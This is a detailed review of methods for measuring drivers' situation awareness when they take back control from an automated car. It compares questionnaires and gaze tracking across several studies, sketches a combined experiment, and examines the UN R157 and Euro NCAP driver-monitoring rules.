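*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found 38 indicators of how a takeover went, but no agreed criterion. Some are reaction times, such as the time until the driver presses a button or makes a first deliberate input. Researchers usually take that input to begin when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent.

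Other indicators describe the driving that follows, such as collisions, the hardest braking and the sharpest steering. Another is minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle at its current speed, and the minimum is the lowest value during the takeover. Researchers can also have trained observers rate a recording of the takeover. If the observers give credit for mirror checks, eye-movement metrics will predict their ratings partly because both depend on where the driver looks.

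A driver can react quickly and still take over badly. Suppose one driver at the roadworks brakes as hard as possible 1.5 seconds after the request and stops in the lane. A second driver spends four seconds checking the mirrors, then slows down, lets the van pass and merges behind it. The first driver reacted sooner and always had at least 5.5 seconds to collision with the cones, while the second had at most 3 seconds when starting to slow down. The first driver therefore scores better on both measures, despite leaving a stationary car on a motorway for the traffic behind to avoid.

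The same conflict appears in research. According to the review, short time budgets tend to produce quick but poor takeovers. Usai, Schäfer and colleagues also saw people trade accuracy for speed after a takeover request in *Participants' Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies* (2024). Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

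Collisions are the least ambiguous outcome. *Highly automated driving* (2025), a study of the abilities drivers need to take over, counted a takeover as successful if the driver hit none of three other vehicles. But this criterion does not distinguish a near miss from a wide margin.

### The dial experiment

The main argument for gaze comes from the dial experiment by de Winter and colleagues, in which 86 students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a line. The visual sampling score counted looks at the correct dial within a one-second window around each crossing, and the performance score counted presses within the same window.

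After each video, the screen went blank and students drew on paper where each pointer had last been. The freeze-probe score was the percentage of the 42 dials (six in each of seven videos) on which they drew the pointer on the correct side of the line.

Across students, visual sampling correlated with performance at 0.78, while the freeze-probe score correlated at only 0.20. For single crossings, the correlation between visual sampling and performance was 0.31. Students put 57.7 per cent of the pointers on the correct side, when guessing would have given 50 per cent, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 10. When asked which dial they would respond to next, they were right 17.1 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate for guessing among six dials.

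Gaze has an advantage in this comparison because the sampling and performance scores describe the same events in the same one-second windows. A student who is not looking at a dial will often miss its pointer crossing the line, so looking was almost part of the response. The freeze-probe questions were about the end of the video, when nearly all the responses were over. In a takeover, this would be like "predicting" a merge from glances made during the merge. It would be more useful to know whether glances in the first three seconds predict what the driver does at seven seconds, a question de Winter and his co-authors leave to future research.

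The scoring may also have raised the correlation. Students pressed the same space bar for all six dials, and crossings came about once a second, so a press meant for one dial could count as a response to another. A student who looked around a lot and pressed often would do well on both scores, even when the presses were not for the dials they had looked at.

The freeze-probe score was also much noisier. Each score was based on 42 right-or-wrong answers, so if every dial were equally hard, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6, which implies a reliability of only about 0.21 (1 − 7.6² ÷ 8.6²). The sampling score was based on about 600 crossings per student, so chance affected it far less. Correcting for the probe's noise would raise its correlation with performance from 0.20 to roughly 0.43. By this estimate, noise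 explains part of the probe's disadvantage, but gaze would still correlate much more strongly with performance.

The task was also very different from a takeover. Students did not steer, had no other activity to interrupt and watched random pointers, which gave them little to understand or anticipate. De Winter and his co-authors reply that they made the task abstract on purpose, to capture how operators monitor instruments for anomalies. They argue that their probe resembles ordinary SAGAT questions, which often ask people to recall where aircraft or cars were. They accept that people would probably remember more in a meaningful task, but see the poor recall as a sign that people act on information they cannot report.

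They also cite Moore and Gugerty, who found that air traffic controllers who spent more time looking at important aircraft did better at their work and on SAGAT. Air traffic control is a richer task than monitoring dials, so the link between gaze and performance is less likely to be limited to dials. But the controllers' SAGAT scores rose along with their performance, so the finding does not support replacing SAGAT with gaze measures.

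### How strongly does awareness predict performance in general?

SAGAT has produced correlations much higher than 0.20. De Winter and his co-authors list correlations with performance of 0.81 among 16 people in a surgical task, 0.66 among 20 in military planning and 0.41 among 41 pilots handling emergencies. They also list studies of 13, 36 and 42 people that found no significant correlation. The highest correlations come from some of the smallest samples, where estimates vary most. With 16 people, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9.

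In one of the stronger results, from a driving study, McGowan and Banbury found a correlation of 0.56 between SAGAT scores and hazard perception test scores among about 38 people. De Winter and his co-authors find this unsurprising, because asking what will happen next is very similar to testing whether someone anticipates hazards. This is a reasonable objection, but it applies at least as strongly to their own experiment, in which people had to look at a dial to respond to it reliably.

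Averages across many studies are lower. *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of ten measures of SA, found an average correlation of 0.26 between SA and performance. The average for each measure was around 0.3, which researchers usually call medium, or lower. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that improving SA may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories of SA may need revision.

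The 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, is more favourable in tone and describes the association with performance as moderate. Its 265 effect sizes, from studies published between 2000 and 2024, also cover seven factors that may affect SA, so only some concern performance. If "moderate" means about 0.3, as it usually does, the two meta-analyses found links of similar size, and their main disagreement is over whether a link of that size matters.

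In Endsley's 2021 review, questions asked at the end of a trial had an average correlation with performance of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. When Bakdash and colleagues added the nonsignificant results she had left out, the averages clearly fell for end-of-trial questions and SAGAT but changed less for SPAM. SAGAT's small lead over SPAM may therefore be due to the selection of results. Hindsight also gives end-of-trial questions an unfair advantage.

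### Which measure did better in takeovers?

The most detailed comparison comes from the 2025 driving-simulator experiment by Liang, Kästle and colleagues. Their 57 drivers each took over nine times on a two-lane motorway, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task beforehand. Each time, they had to press a button, change lanes to avoid a crash ahead and hand control back to the car. The experiment gave 466 usable takeovers.

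The researchers first trained an XGBoost model to predict each outcome from facts about the driver, such as age, experience and driving style. They then added the SA measures (four self-ratings adapted from SART and 13 gaze metrics) to see how much the prediction error fell. They also tried adding measures of spare capacity (how capable drivers felt of handling the takeover minus how demanding they found it), including 12 further gaze metrics.

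The table shows the reduction in error compared with the model that used only driver characteristics. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Outcome | SA added | Spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button | 9.2%* | 2.8% |
| Time to first look at the road | 9.7%* | 1.2% |
| Time to first deliberate input | 5.6%* | 11.8%* |
| Driver's rating of the risk | 13.0%* | 25.9%* |
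| Driver's satisfaction with the takeover | 16.3%* | 37.1%* |
| Minimum time to collision | −0.8% | 3.0% |
| Sharpest steering | 3.4% | 10.0%* |
| Hardest acceleration | 0.7% | 13.9%* |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% | 13.1%* |

The SA measures helped to predict all three reaction times but none of the four objective measures of takeover quality. Measures of spare capacity helped to predict three of those four. Neither group of measures helped to predict minimum time to collision.

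The published results also allow a rough comparison of ratings and gaze. For most outcomes, the researchers trained another model on only the significant predictors and reported how much each contributed. The next table adds up these contributions, using SA measures for the first two outcomes and spare-capacity measures for the other four. Some rows don't total 100 because of rounding.

| Outcome | Ratings of the takeover | Gaze metrics | Driver characteristics |
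|---|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Time to first look at the road | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Time to first deliberate input | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Sharpest steering | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Hardest acceleration | 10% | 76% | 14% |
| Hardest braking | 59% | 35% | 7% |

Neither measure was the better predictor for every outcome. Ratings and gaze contributed about equally to predicting the button press, gaze contributed more for steering and acceleration, and ratings contributed more for braking. Gaze has an advantage in predicting the first look at the road because that outcome is itself an eye movement. The recordings also ran from 30 seconds before the request until the end of the lane change, so some of the glances used as predictors may have come after the reaction they were supposed to predict.

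The conclusion that spare capacity matters more than SA for takeover quality depends partly on how the researchers classified the gaze metrics. They counted how soon, how often and for how long drivers looked at the mirrors as measures of spare capacity, although many researchers would treat these as signs of SA. If they had classified them that way, they would have attributed more of the prediction of steering and acceleration to SA.

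But the mirror metrics did not predict better takeovers. Drivers who looked at the mirrors more often and for longer tended to steer more sharply, accelerate harder and brake harder. Traffic may explain this, because a driver among 20 vehicles per kilometre has more to check and less room to merge than one on an empty road. The models did not include traffic density, so the mirror metrics may have reflected how busy the road was rather than how well the driver understood it.

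The ratings have a different weakness. Drivers gave them after the takeover, so hindsight could have influenced them. The 37.1 per cent improvement in predicting satisfaction is also unsurprising, because how capable drivers feel is closely related to how satisfied they are with their performance.

According to Liang, Kästle and their co-authors, other takeover studies also link SA more consistently to quick reactions than to good driving. Clark, McLaughlin and Feng found that drivers with lower SA took longer to press a takeover button. Jia, Huang and Du (2024) found that higher SA did not always shorten takeover time, especially in complex situations, and did not necessarily improve acceleration, time to collision or road position. Agrawal and Peeta (2021) found that SA before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk, the intensity of the response or the car's path, whereas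 mental stress made these worse.

Two other studies they cite, by van den Beukel and van der Voort and by Tan and Zhang, did find that drivers with higher SA were more successful at taking over safely, but Schwindt and colleagues found no correlation between their SAGAT scores and takeover performance. Among studies that used gaze alone, Wan and colleagues' score was related to reaction time, but reaction time cannot establish that drivers took over well.

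### Is performance a fair test of an awareness measure?

A valid measure of situation awareness can predict takeovers poorly, because awareness is only one influence on them. A driver may know exactly where a nearby van is and still steer badly after ten minutes of reading. Suppose that drivers' true awareness correlates at 0.3 with takeover quality. A questionnaire that correlates at 0.9 with true awareness would then be expected to correlate at only 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3) with takeover quality, if its scores are related to quality only through awareness.

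A measure can also predict takeover quality well without measuring SA. For example, tired drivers may blink slowly and brake late, so blink duration might correlate at 0.5 with takeover quality but only 0.1 with what drivers know about the traffic. A researcher who judged by prediction alone would then choose blink duration over the questionnaire.

Drivers' abilities can have a similar effect. *Highly automated driving* scored SA by having drivers mark the vehicles they remembered on a picture of the scene, but found that working memory was the most important determinant of a collision-free takeover. Good working memory could help with both tasks, so the SA score could correlate with success even if knowing where the vehicles were did not cause it.

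The hazard may affect how well a driver takes over more than anything about the driver. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers took over for either a pedestrian or a crash ahead, with no other task, during a conversation or while doing a memory task. They made longer, more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians and faster, more stable ones for crashes. The other tasks had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. An experiment that mixes hazards will therefore contain large differences in performance that we should not expect any measure of the driver's awareness to explain.

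If researchers can always blame a weak correlation on skill, luck or the hazard, no result can count against an SA measure. Bakdash and colleagues raise this concern about SA theory as a whole.

Researchers can reduce the problem by stating, before they collect data, which outcome each piece of knowledge should affect. They could start from the *PADA-AD Test* (2022), a standardised takeover test that groups performance measures by whether they mainly concern perceiving the request, assessing the situation and deciding, or carrying out the action, although the groups can overlap. Reaction time belongs to the first group, so it is a weak test of whether a driver has understood the traffic.

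At the roadworks, knowing about the van should affect whether the driver leaves room for it when merging, but it need not affect how quickly the driver takes hold of the wheel. Researchers could test this by showing the van's position on a display to a random half of the drivers, with the same traffic and time budget for everyone. If the drivers who saw the display had higher SAGAT scores for the van and left it more room than the others, that would be better evidence that the questions measure useful knowledge than a correlation between SAGAT scores and reaction time. They could then check whether glances at the van before the merge predicted how much room drivers left as well as the SAGAT answers did.

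## What does each method cost, and which should a study or a car use?

In a simulator, researchers can show the van's position to half of the drivers with little more than a change to the display, but finding out what the drivers then know takes far more work. Researchers have to write and check questions before the experiment, while gaze recordings take more time afterwards because someone has to work out what each driver was looking at.

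The table compares five methods for a takeover that lasts a few seconds. In-drive probes are questions like those in SPAM, and scene-referenced scores compare gaze with what the driver needed to see.

| | SAGAT | In-drive probes | SART | Area-based gaze metrics | Scene-referenced gaze scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusiveness | High, stops the takeover | High in urgent takeovers | Low, comes afterwards | Low, apart from any glasses | Low, apart from any glasses |
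| Use on real roads | Only as questions after parking | In calm stretches | Yes | Yes | Only with good data on traffic |
| Time resolution | One moment per freeze | One moment per question | Whole event | Continuous | Continuous, if the traffic data are |
| SA levels reached | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3, with few questions | Driver's impression only | Mostly 1 | 1, with hints of 2 and 3 |
| Preparation | Questions and answers for each scenario | Short questions, timed in advance | Very little | Areas and calibration | Also a list of what drivers must check, and when |
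| Equipment | Simulator that can freeze and log traffic | Audio and a timer | Form or tablet | Eye tracker | Eye tracker and traffic data |
| Data loss | Usually small | Late or missing answers | Usually small | Sometimes over a third of participants | Lost gaze plus undetected objects |
| Main threat to validity | Forgetting, and preparing for questions | The question prompts a look | Hindsight and workload | Looking without noticing | Wrong choice of what matters |

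### Where the time and money go

Most of the work in using SAGAT goes into preparing its questions. Schwindt and colleagues surveyed 78 people before settling on their 21 questions. Each new traffic scene also needs its own answers, so four versions of the roadworks scene would need 84, and an expert would have to judge many of the answers at levels 2 and 3. A pilot test is also worthwhile, because a question that nearly everyone gets wrong, as happened with navigation in that study, does not help distinguish between drivers.

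Eye tracking needs calibration for each driver, which took 40 seconds with the camera system that Araluce and colleagues used. Glasses with a built-in tracker can still track the eyes when the head turns, but their scene camera turns too, so even a fixed mirror keeps changing position in the video. Tracker glasses can also be hard to wear with a driver's own glasses. For this reason, the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a trial of takeovers in two simulators, excluded people who needed glasses to drive or read.

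That trial also gives an idea of how much gaze data there is to analyse. Its 87 participants each completed eight drives with at least 30 seconds of interest, which makes about 5.8 hours of recording. At 50 samples a second, that is about a million gaze samples. Software can assign many of these to the road or a mirror, but a moving vehicle such as a van is harder to label because its position changes from frame to frame. If an analyst needed ten minutes to code each minute of video by hand, the job would take 58 hours, not counting checks by a second person. In a simulator, the log of every vehicle's position can replace much of the hand coding.

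Published figures on data loss are hard to compare because researchers often combine several causes. The Department for Transport trial recruited 97 people, or 96 according to its analysis section, and lost about one in ten to simulator sickness, failure to follow instructions or missing data. Its report does not give a separate figure for eye-tracking losses. In the 2017 clip experiment, 21 of 34 people had usable gaze data, a loss of 38 per cent. Wan and colleagues kept 27 of 42 people, a loss of 36 per cent, but poor gaze recordings may not account for all of it. Liang, Kästle and colleagues kept 466 of a possible 513 takeovers, a loss of 9 per cent.

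Recordings that researchers keep can also be missing data. The trial's average looking times for all seven areas of interest add up to about 25 seconds at one site and 27.5 at the other, although the period lasted at least 30 seconds. Blinks and jumps between fixations probably explain part of the gap. If the rest came from lost tracking during large head movements, the missing data would include some of the mirror checks that researchers most want to count.

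### The UK's "user in charge" trial

In UK proposals for automated vehicles, a user in charge is a person who can operate the controls but is not legally the driver while the car drives itself. The user becomes the driver again on taking back control. The Department for Transport wanted to know which activities the user could safely do before then, and how to measure whether they had regained awareness. The research agency Lacuna ran the trial with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University.

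Participants watched a film on a mounted phone, played Tetris on a handheld one, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water and pretended to eat popcorn by moving cotton balls into a cup on their chest. In two further drives they did nothing. After two to four minutes, a beep sounded and a written message asked them to take control as soon as they felt ready and safe.

In the roadworks scenario, the car was travelling at 68 mph (109 km/h) and the driver needed to slow down. In the congestion scenario, the car was travelling at 37 mph (60 km/h) as traffic cleared, and the driver needed to speed up. The researchers recorded gaze, pupil size, driving and video of the cabin. After each drive, participants completed SART and a workload questionnaire. The researchers did not ask SAGAT questions, so they had no direct test of what drivers knew.

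Average takeover times for each activity ranged from 2.8 to 5.3 seconds, but one person who had been reading a magazine took 24.4 seconds. People who had been using a phone often started driving without properly putting it aside, for example by leaving a film playing. Cabin video was valuable because a quick takeover time alone would have made these drivers look well prepared.

Drivers spent more than 21 seconds looking at the road, but only about 0.6 seconds looking at the rear-view and right-side mirrors combined. The Department for Transport report takes this as a sign that they had not regained full awareness. That may be right, but the task also gave them little reason to check the mirrors. They were already in the slow lane, neither scenario required a lane change, and no vehicle in the simulation overtook or changed lanes. Glancing behind before braking would still have been good practice.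 But without questions about the traffic, the trial cannot show whether drivers who didn't glance behind knew less about it.

SART scores did not differ significantly between activities. The averages ranged from 34.1 per cent, for roadworks with no activity, to 38.3 per cent, for roadworks or congestion after the popcorn task. SART may not have been sensitive to what drivers knew, since undistracted drivers should otherwise have scored near the top in both scenarios. Or awareness may really have been similar by the time participants rated it, after 30 seconds of manual driving.

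Two of the trial's other indicators also have problems. The researchers took reaching a target speed as a sign of level 2 awareness. For roadworks the target was 60 mph, so a driver could meet it while still 10 mph over the posted limit, and could do so by slowing down with the traffic. The average times were 14 to 19 seconds at UCL and 3 to 5 seconds at Loughborough, a gap much larger than any difference between activities. With no activity, they were 18.9 seconds at UCL and 2.6 seconds at Loughborough. The simulators or procedures probably explain more of this gap than awareness does.

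The researchers also divided the change in pupil size by the time from the takeover request until the driver reached the target speed. A change of 0.5 mm gives a rate of 0.1 mm per second for a driver who takes 5 seconds and 0.025 for one who takes 20. Drivers who take longer would therefore seem less alert even if their pupils had changed by the same amount.

The report lists several other limits. Drivers at UCL took over by steering or using the pedals, while those at Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to press a button. The speed-limit sign always showed the same number, so people could learn it. The trial included no fully manual drive to show how each person normally drove. It gives useful evidence about how people put activities aside, but it did not produce the intended threshold for adequate awareness.

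### Choosing by purpose

The evidence favours SAGAT for comparing two interfaces in a simulator, with separate results for each level of awareness. Gaze metrics can mislead because a good display may let drivers learn more while looking less, as happened with one display that Zhu and colleagues tested. SAGAT cannot show that better-informed drivers will also merge more safely, because the link between awareness and performance is weak, so researchers also need some takeovers without a freeze.

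To explain why takeovers fail, a study needs scene-referenced gaze data, supported by questions. Suppose a driver merges into the path of a van. If the recording shows that the driver never looked at the left mirror or the next lane, the driver probably didn't know the van was there, although they may have seen it in their peripheral vision. If the driver did look at the van, they could have misjudged its speed, forgotten it or steered clumsily. SAGAT questions asked in matching takeovers can show which gaps in knowledge are common, but not what this driver knew during the merge.

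Glance times can also show a delay that doesn't appear in takeover times. The Department for Transport report describes a study by Vogelpohl and colleagues in which distracted drivers took control fairly quickly but first looked at a side mirror or the speedometer up to five seconds later than undistracted drivers.

On real roads, area-based gaze is the most practical main measure because researchers cannot freeze the traffic to ask questions. Once the driver has parked, researchers can add a few factual questions, as in the Delft study of left turns, and a self-rating of how confident the driver felt, though drivers will have forgotten some of what they knew by then. Researchers also can't safely stage a van approaching at speed, so on-road trials will provide the least evidence about the most dangerous takeovers.

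For live monitoring, a car has to rely mainly on signals it can collect without questioning the driver. The evidence supports using gaze to detect a likely problem, such as a driver who starts to steer left without having looked left, but not treating a completed look as proof of awareness. The car could respond to a missing look by highlighting the mirror or keeping control for longer. Some of these responses would be unnecessary, since drivers sometimes notice vehicles they never look at directly.

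### A study that uses both

Suppose researchers want to find out whether they can learn as much from drivers' glances at the van as from questions about it. They recruit enough people to get usable data from 120 drivers, roughly the number needed to detect a correlation of 0.255. Each driver goes through eight takeovers at roadworks, each with a time budget of ten seconds. The closed lane, the speed limit and the position and speed of surrounding vehicles change each time, so drivers can't reuse earlier answers.

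A computer picks four of each driver's eight takeovers at random and freezes them at either three or six seconds. Neither the driver nor the researcher in the room knows in advance which ones, so it is harder to prepare for a particular freeze. Comparing the two freeze times shows whether awareness is growing. A frozen takeover ends there, so that driving after a long pause isn't mistaken for a normal response.

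At each freeze, the driver answers ten questions: four at level 1, three at level 2 and three at level 3. Questions about the adjacent lane come first to limit forgetting. At the pace of Schwindt and colleagues' test, the ten questions take about three minutes, so four freezes add about 12 minutes to the session.

The eye tracker runs throughout all eight takeovers. To compare gaze with answers, the researchers use only glances from before the freeze, because later ones could not have influenced the answers. They apply the same three- and six-second limits to the uninterrupted takeovers, so that glances during the merge do not count.

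The four uninterrupted takeovers provide the performance data, such as how much room the driver leaves for the van. After each one, the driver gives three short ratings, for understanding, demand and attention supplied. The researchers report these separately, to avoid the problem with SART totals, and compare them with the SAGAT answers to look for overconfidence. They do not use the ratings to predict the merge, because drivers give them afterwards and hindsight may have influenced them.

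Expecting questions may still change how people look at the road. To check this, another 40 drivers go through the same takeovers with no freezes and no mention of any. If they look at the mirrors less than the main group does, the questions have probably changed where the main group looks.

The researchers analyse each level of situation awareness separately so that questions about anticipation do not hide a link between gaze and perception. They also report the link between gaze and knowledge both across drivers and across each driver's own takeovers. The second is the one that matters for monitoring.

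A direct comparison of SAGAT and gaze as predictors of merging performance favors gaze, because gaze can be recorded in the same takeover as the merge, while SAGAT scores come from different takeovers. A fairer test takes each driver's average gaze score from the frozen takeovers too, so that both measures predict how the driver merges on other occasions.

Individual scores will remain rough because each driver answers only 12 level 3 questions over the four freezes. If a driver has a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right, luck alone would typically move the score by about 14 percentage points. The design can estimate how the measures are related across the group, but it would be a poor way to certify that one driver is aware.

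Data loss raises a study's budget substantially. The UK trial paid each participant £90 for about an hour and a half. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit 134 people for the main group with a 10 per cent loss, costing £12,060, or 194 people with the clip experiment's 38 per cent loss, costing £17,460. Staff and simulator time would rise too.

### What cars have to detect

The 2023 text of United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, separates a driver's availability from attentiveness. While the car drives itself, it must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. It may treat the driver as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. If the driver is judged unavailable, the car must give a warning, and it must request a takeover if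 the warning continues for 15 seconds. A driver absorbed in a phone game could pass this availability check by blinking and moving their head.

After a takeover request, the system may switch off once the driver takes hold of the wheel and the system confirms that the driver is attentive. This is the stricter check, but looking mainly at the road ahead is enough to pass it. The driver can also switch the system off by holding the wheel and braking harder than the system does, and the regulation sets no gaze condition for this. The car does not have to establish in either case that the driver knows about the van.

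Later changes to the regulation have mostly dealt with matters other than driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a supplement on engine restarts and lane changes but mentions no change to monitoring.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has more detailed tests. They are not legal requirements, but carmakers have a strong incentive to do well in them. The July version of its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers 25 points for driver monitoring, which a car earns by responding to the following states.

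| State | How the protocol defines it |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road ahead lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Looks away adding up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a phone |
| Impairment | Drowsiness above a set level, or effects of alcohol or drugs |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds |
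| Unresponsive driver | No look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for at least 6 seconds |

These definitions concern a person who is supposed to be driving, so most of them are of little use for judging readiness while the car is in charge. They apply again once the driver has taken over. The protocol comes closest to covering awareness in its description of short distraction, which ends when the driver has looked at the road long enough to interpret the situation fully. However, the car measures only the driver's looking, not their interpretation.

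The two sets of rules treat mirrors differently. Under the UN regulation, looking at the rear-view mirrors counts as attentive. Euro NCAP counts a look of 3 to 4 seconds at a mirror as a long distraction, though it gives no points for warning the driver about it. A driver who watches a van in the mirror for three seconds to judge its speed might be attentive under one set of rules and distracted under the other. Both classifications are defensible, because the driver is learning about the van but missing whatever happens ahead.

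Euro NCAP also requires monitoring to work in light ranging from bright daylight (100,000 lux) to near darkness (1 lux), and with drivers who have face masks, beards or lightly tinted glasses. The system may stop working if the driver wears very dark sunglasses or has a hat or fringe over the eyes, but it must tell the driver within ten seconds, a gap that would cover the whole roadworks takeover.

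A car can make good use of gaze data without measuring what the driver has understood. To earn points, it must change the timing of its collision warning or automatic braking by at least 200 milliseconds when the driver is distracted, to allow for a slower reaction. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 5.6 metres in that time. European Union rules on distraction warnings, set out in a document published by the Council of the European Union, also require systems to monitor whether the driver's gaze falls within set areas, by day and by night.

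A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems may soon apply alongside No. 157. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of a proposed correction to the draft, refers to a criterion based on gaze towards the area relevant to the driving task. For a driver about to change lanes, that area could reasonably include the mirror that shows the van, but the criterion would still concern only where the driver looks.
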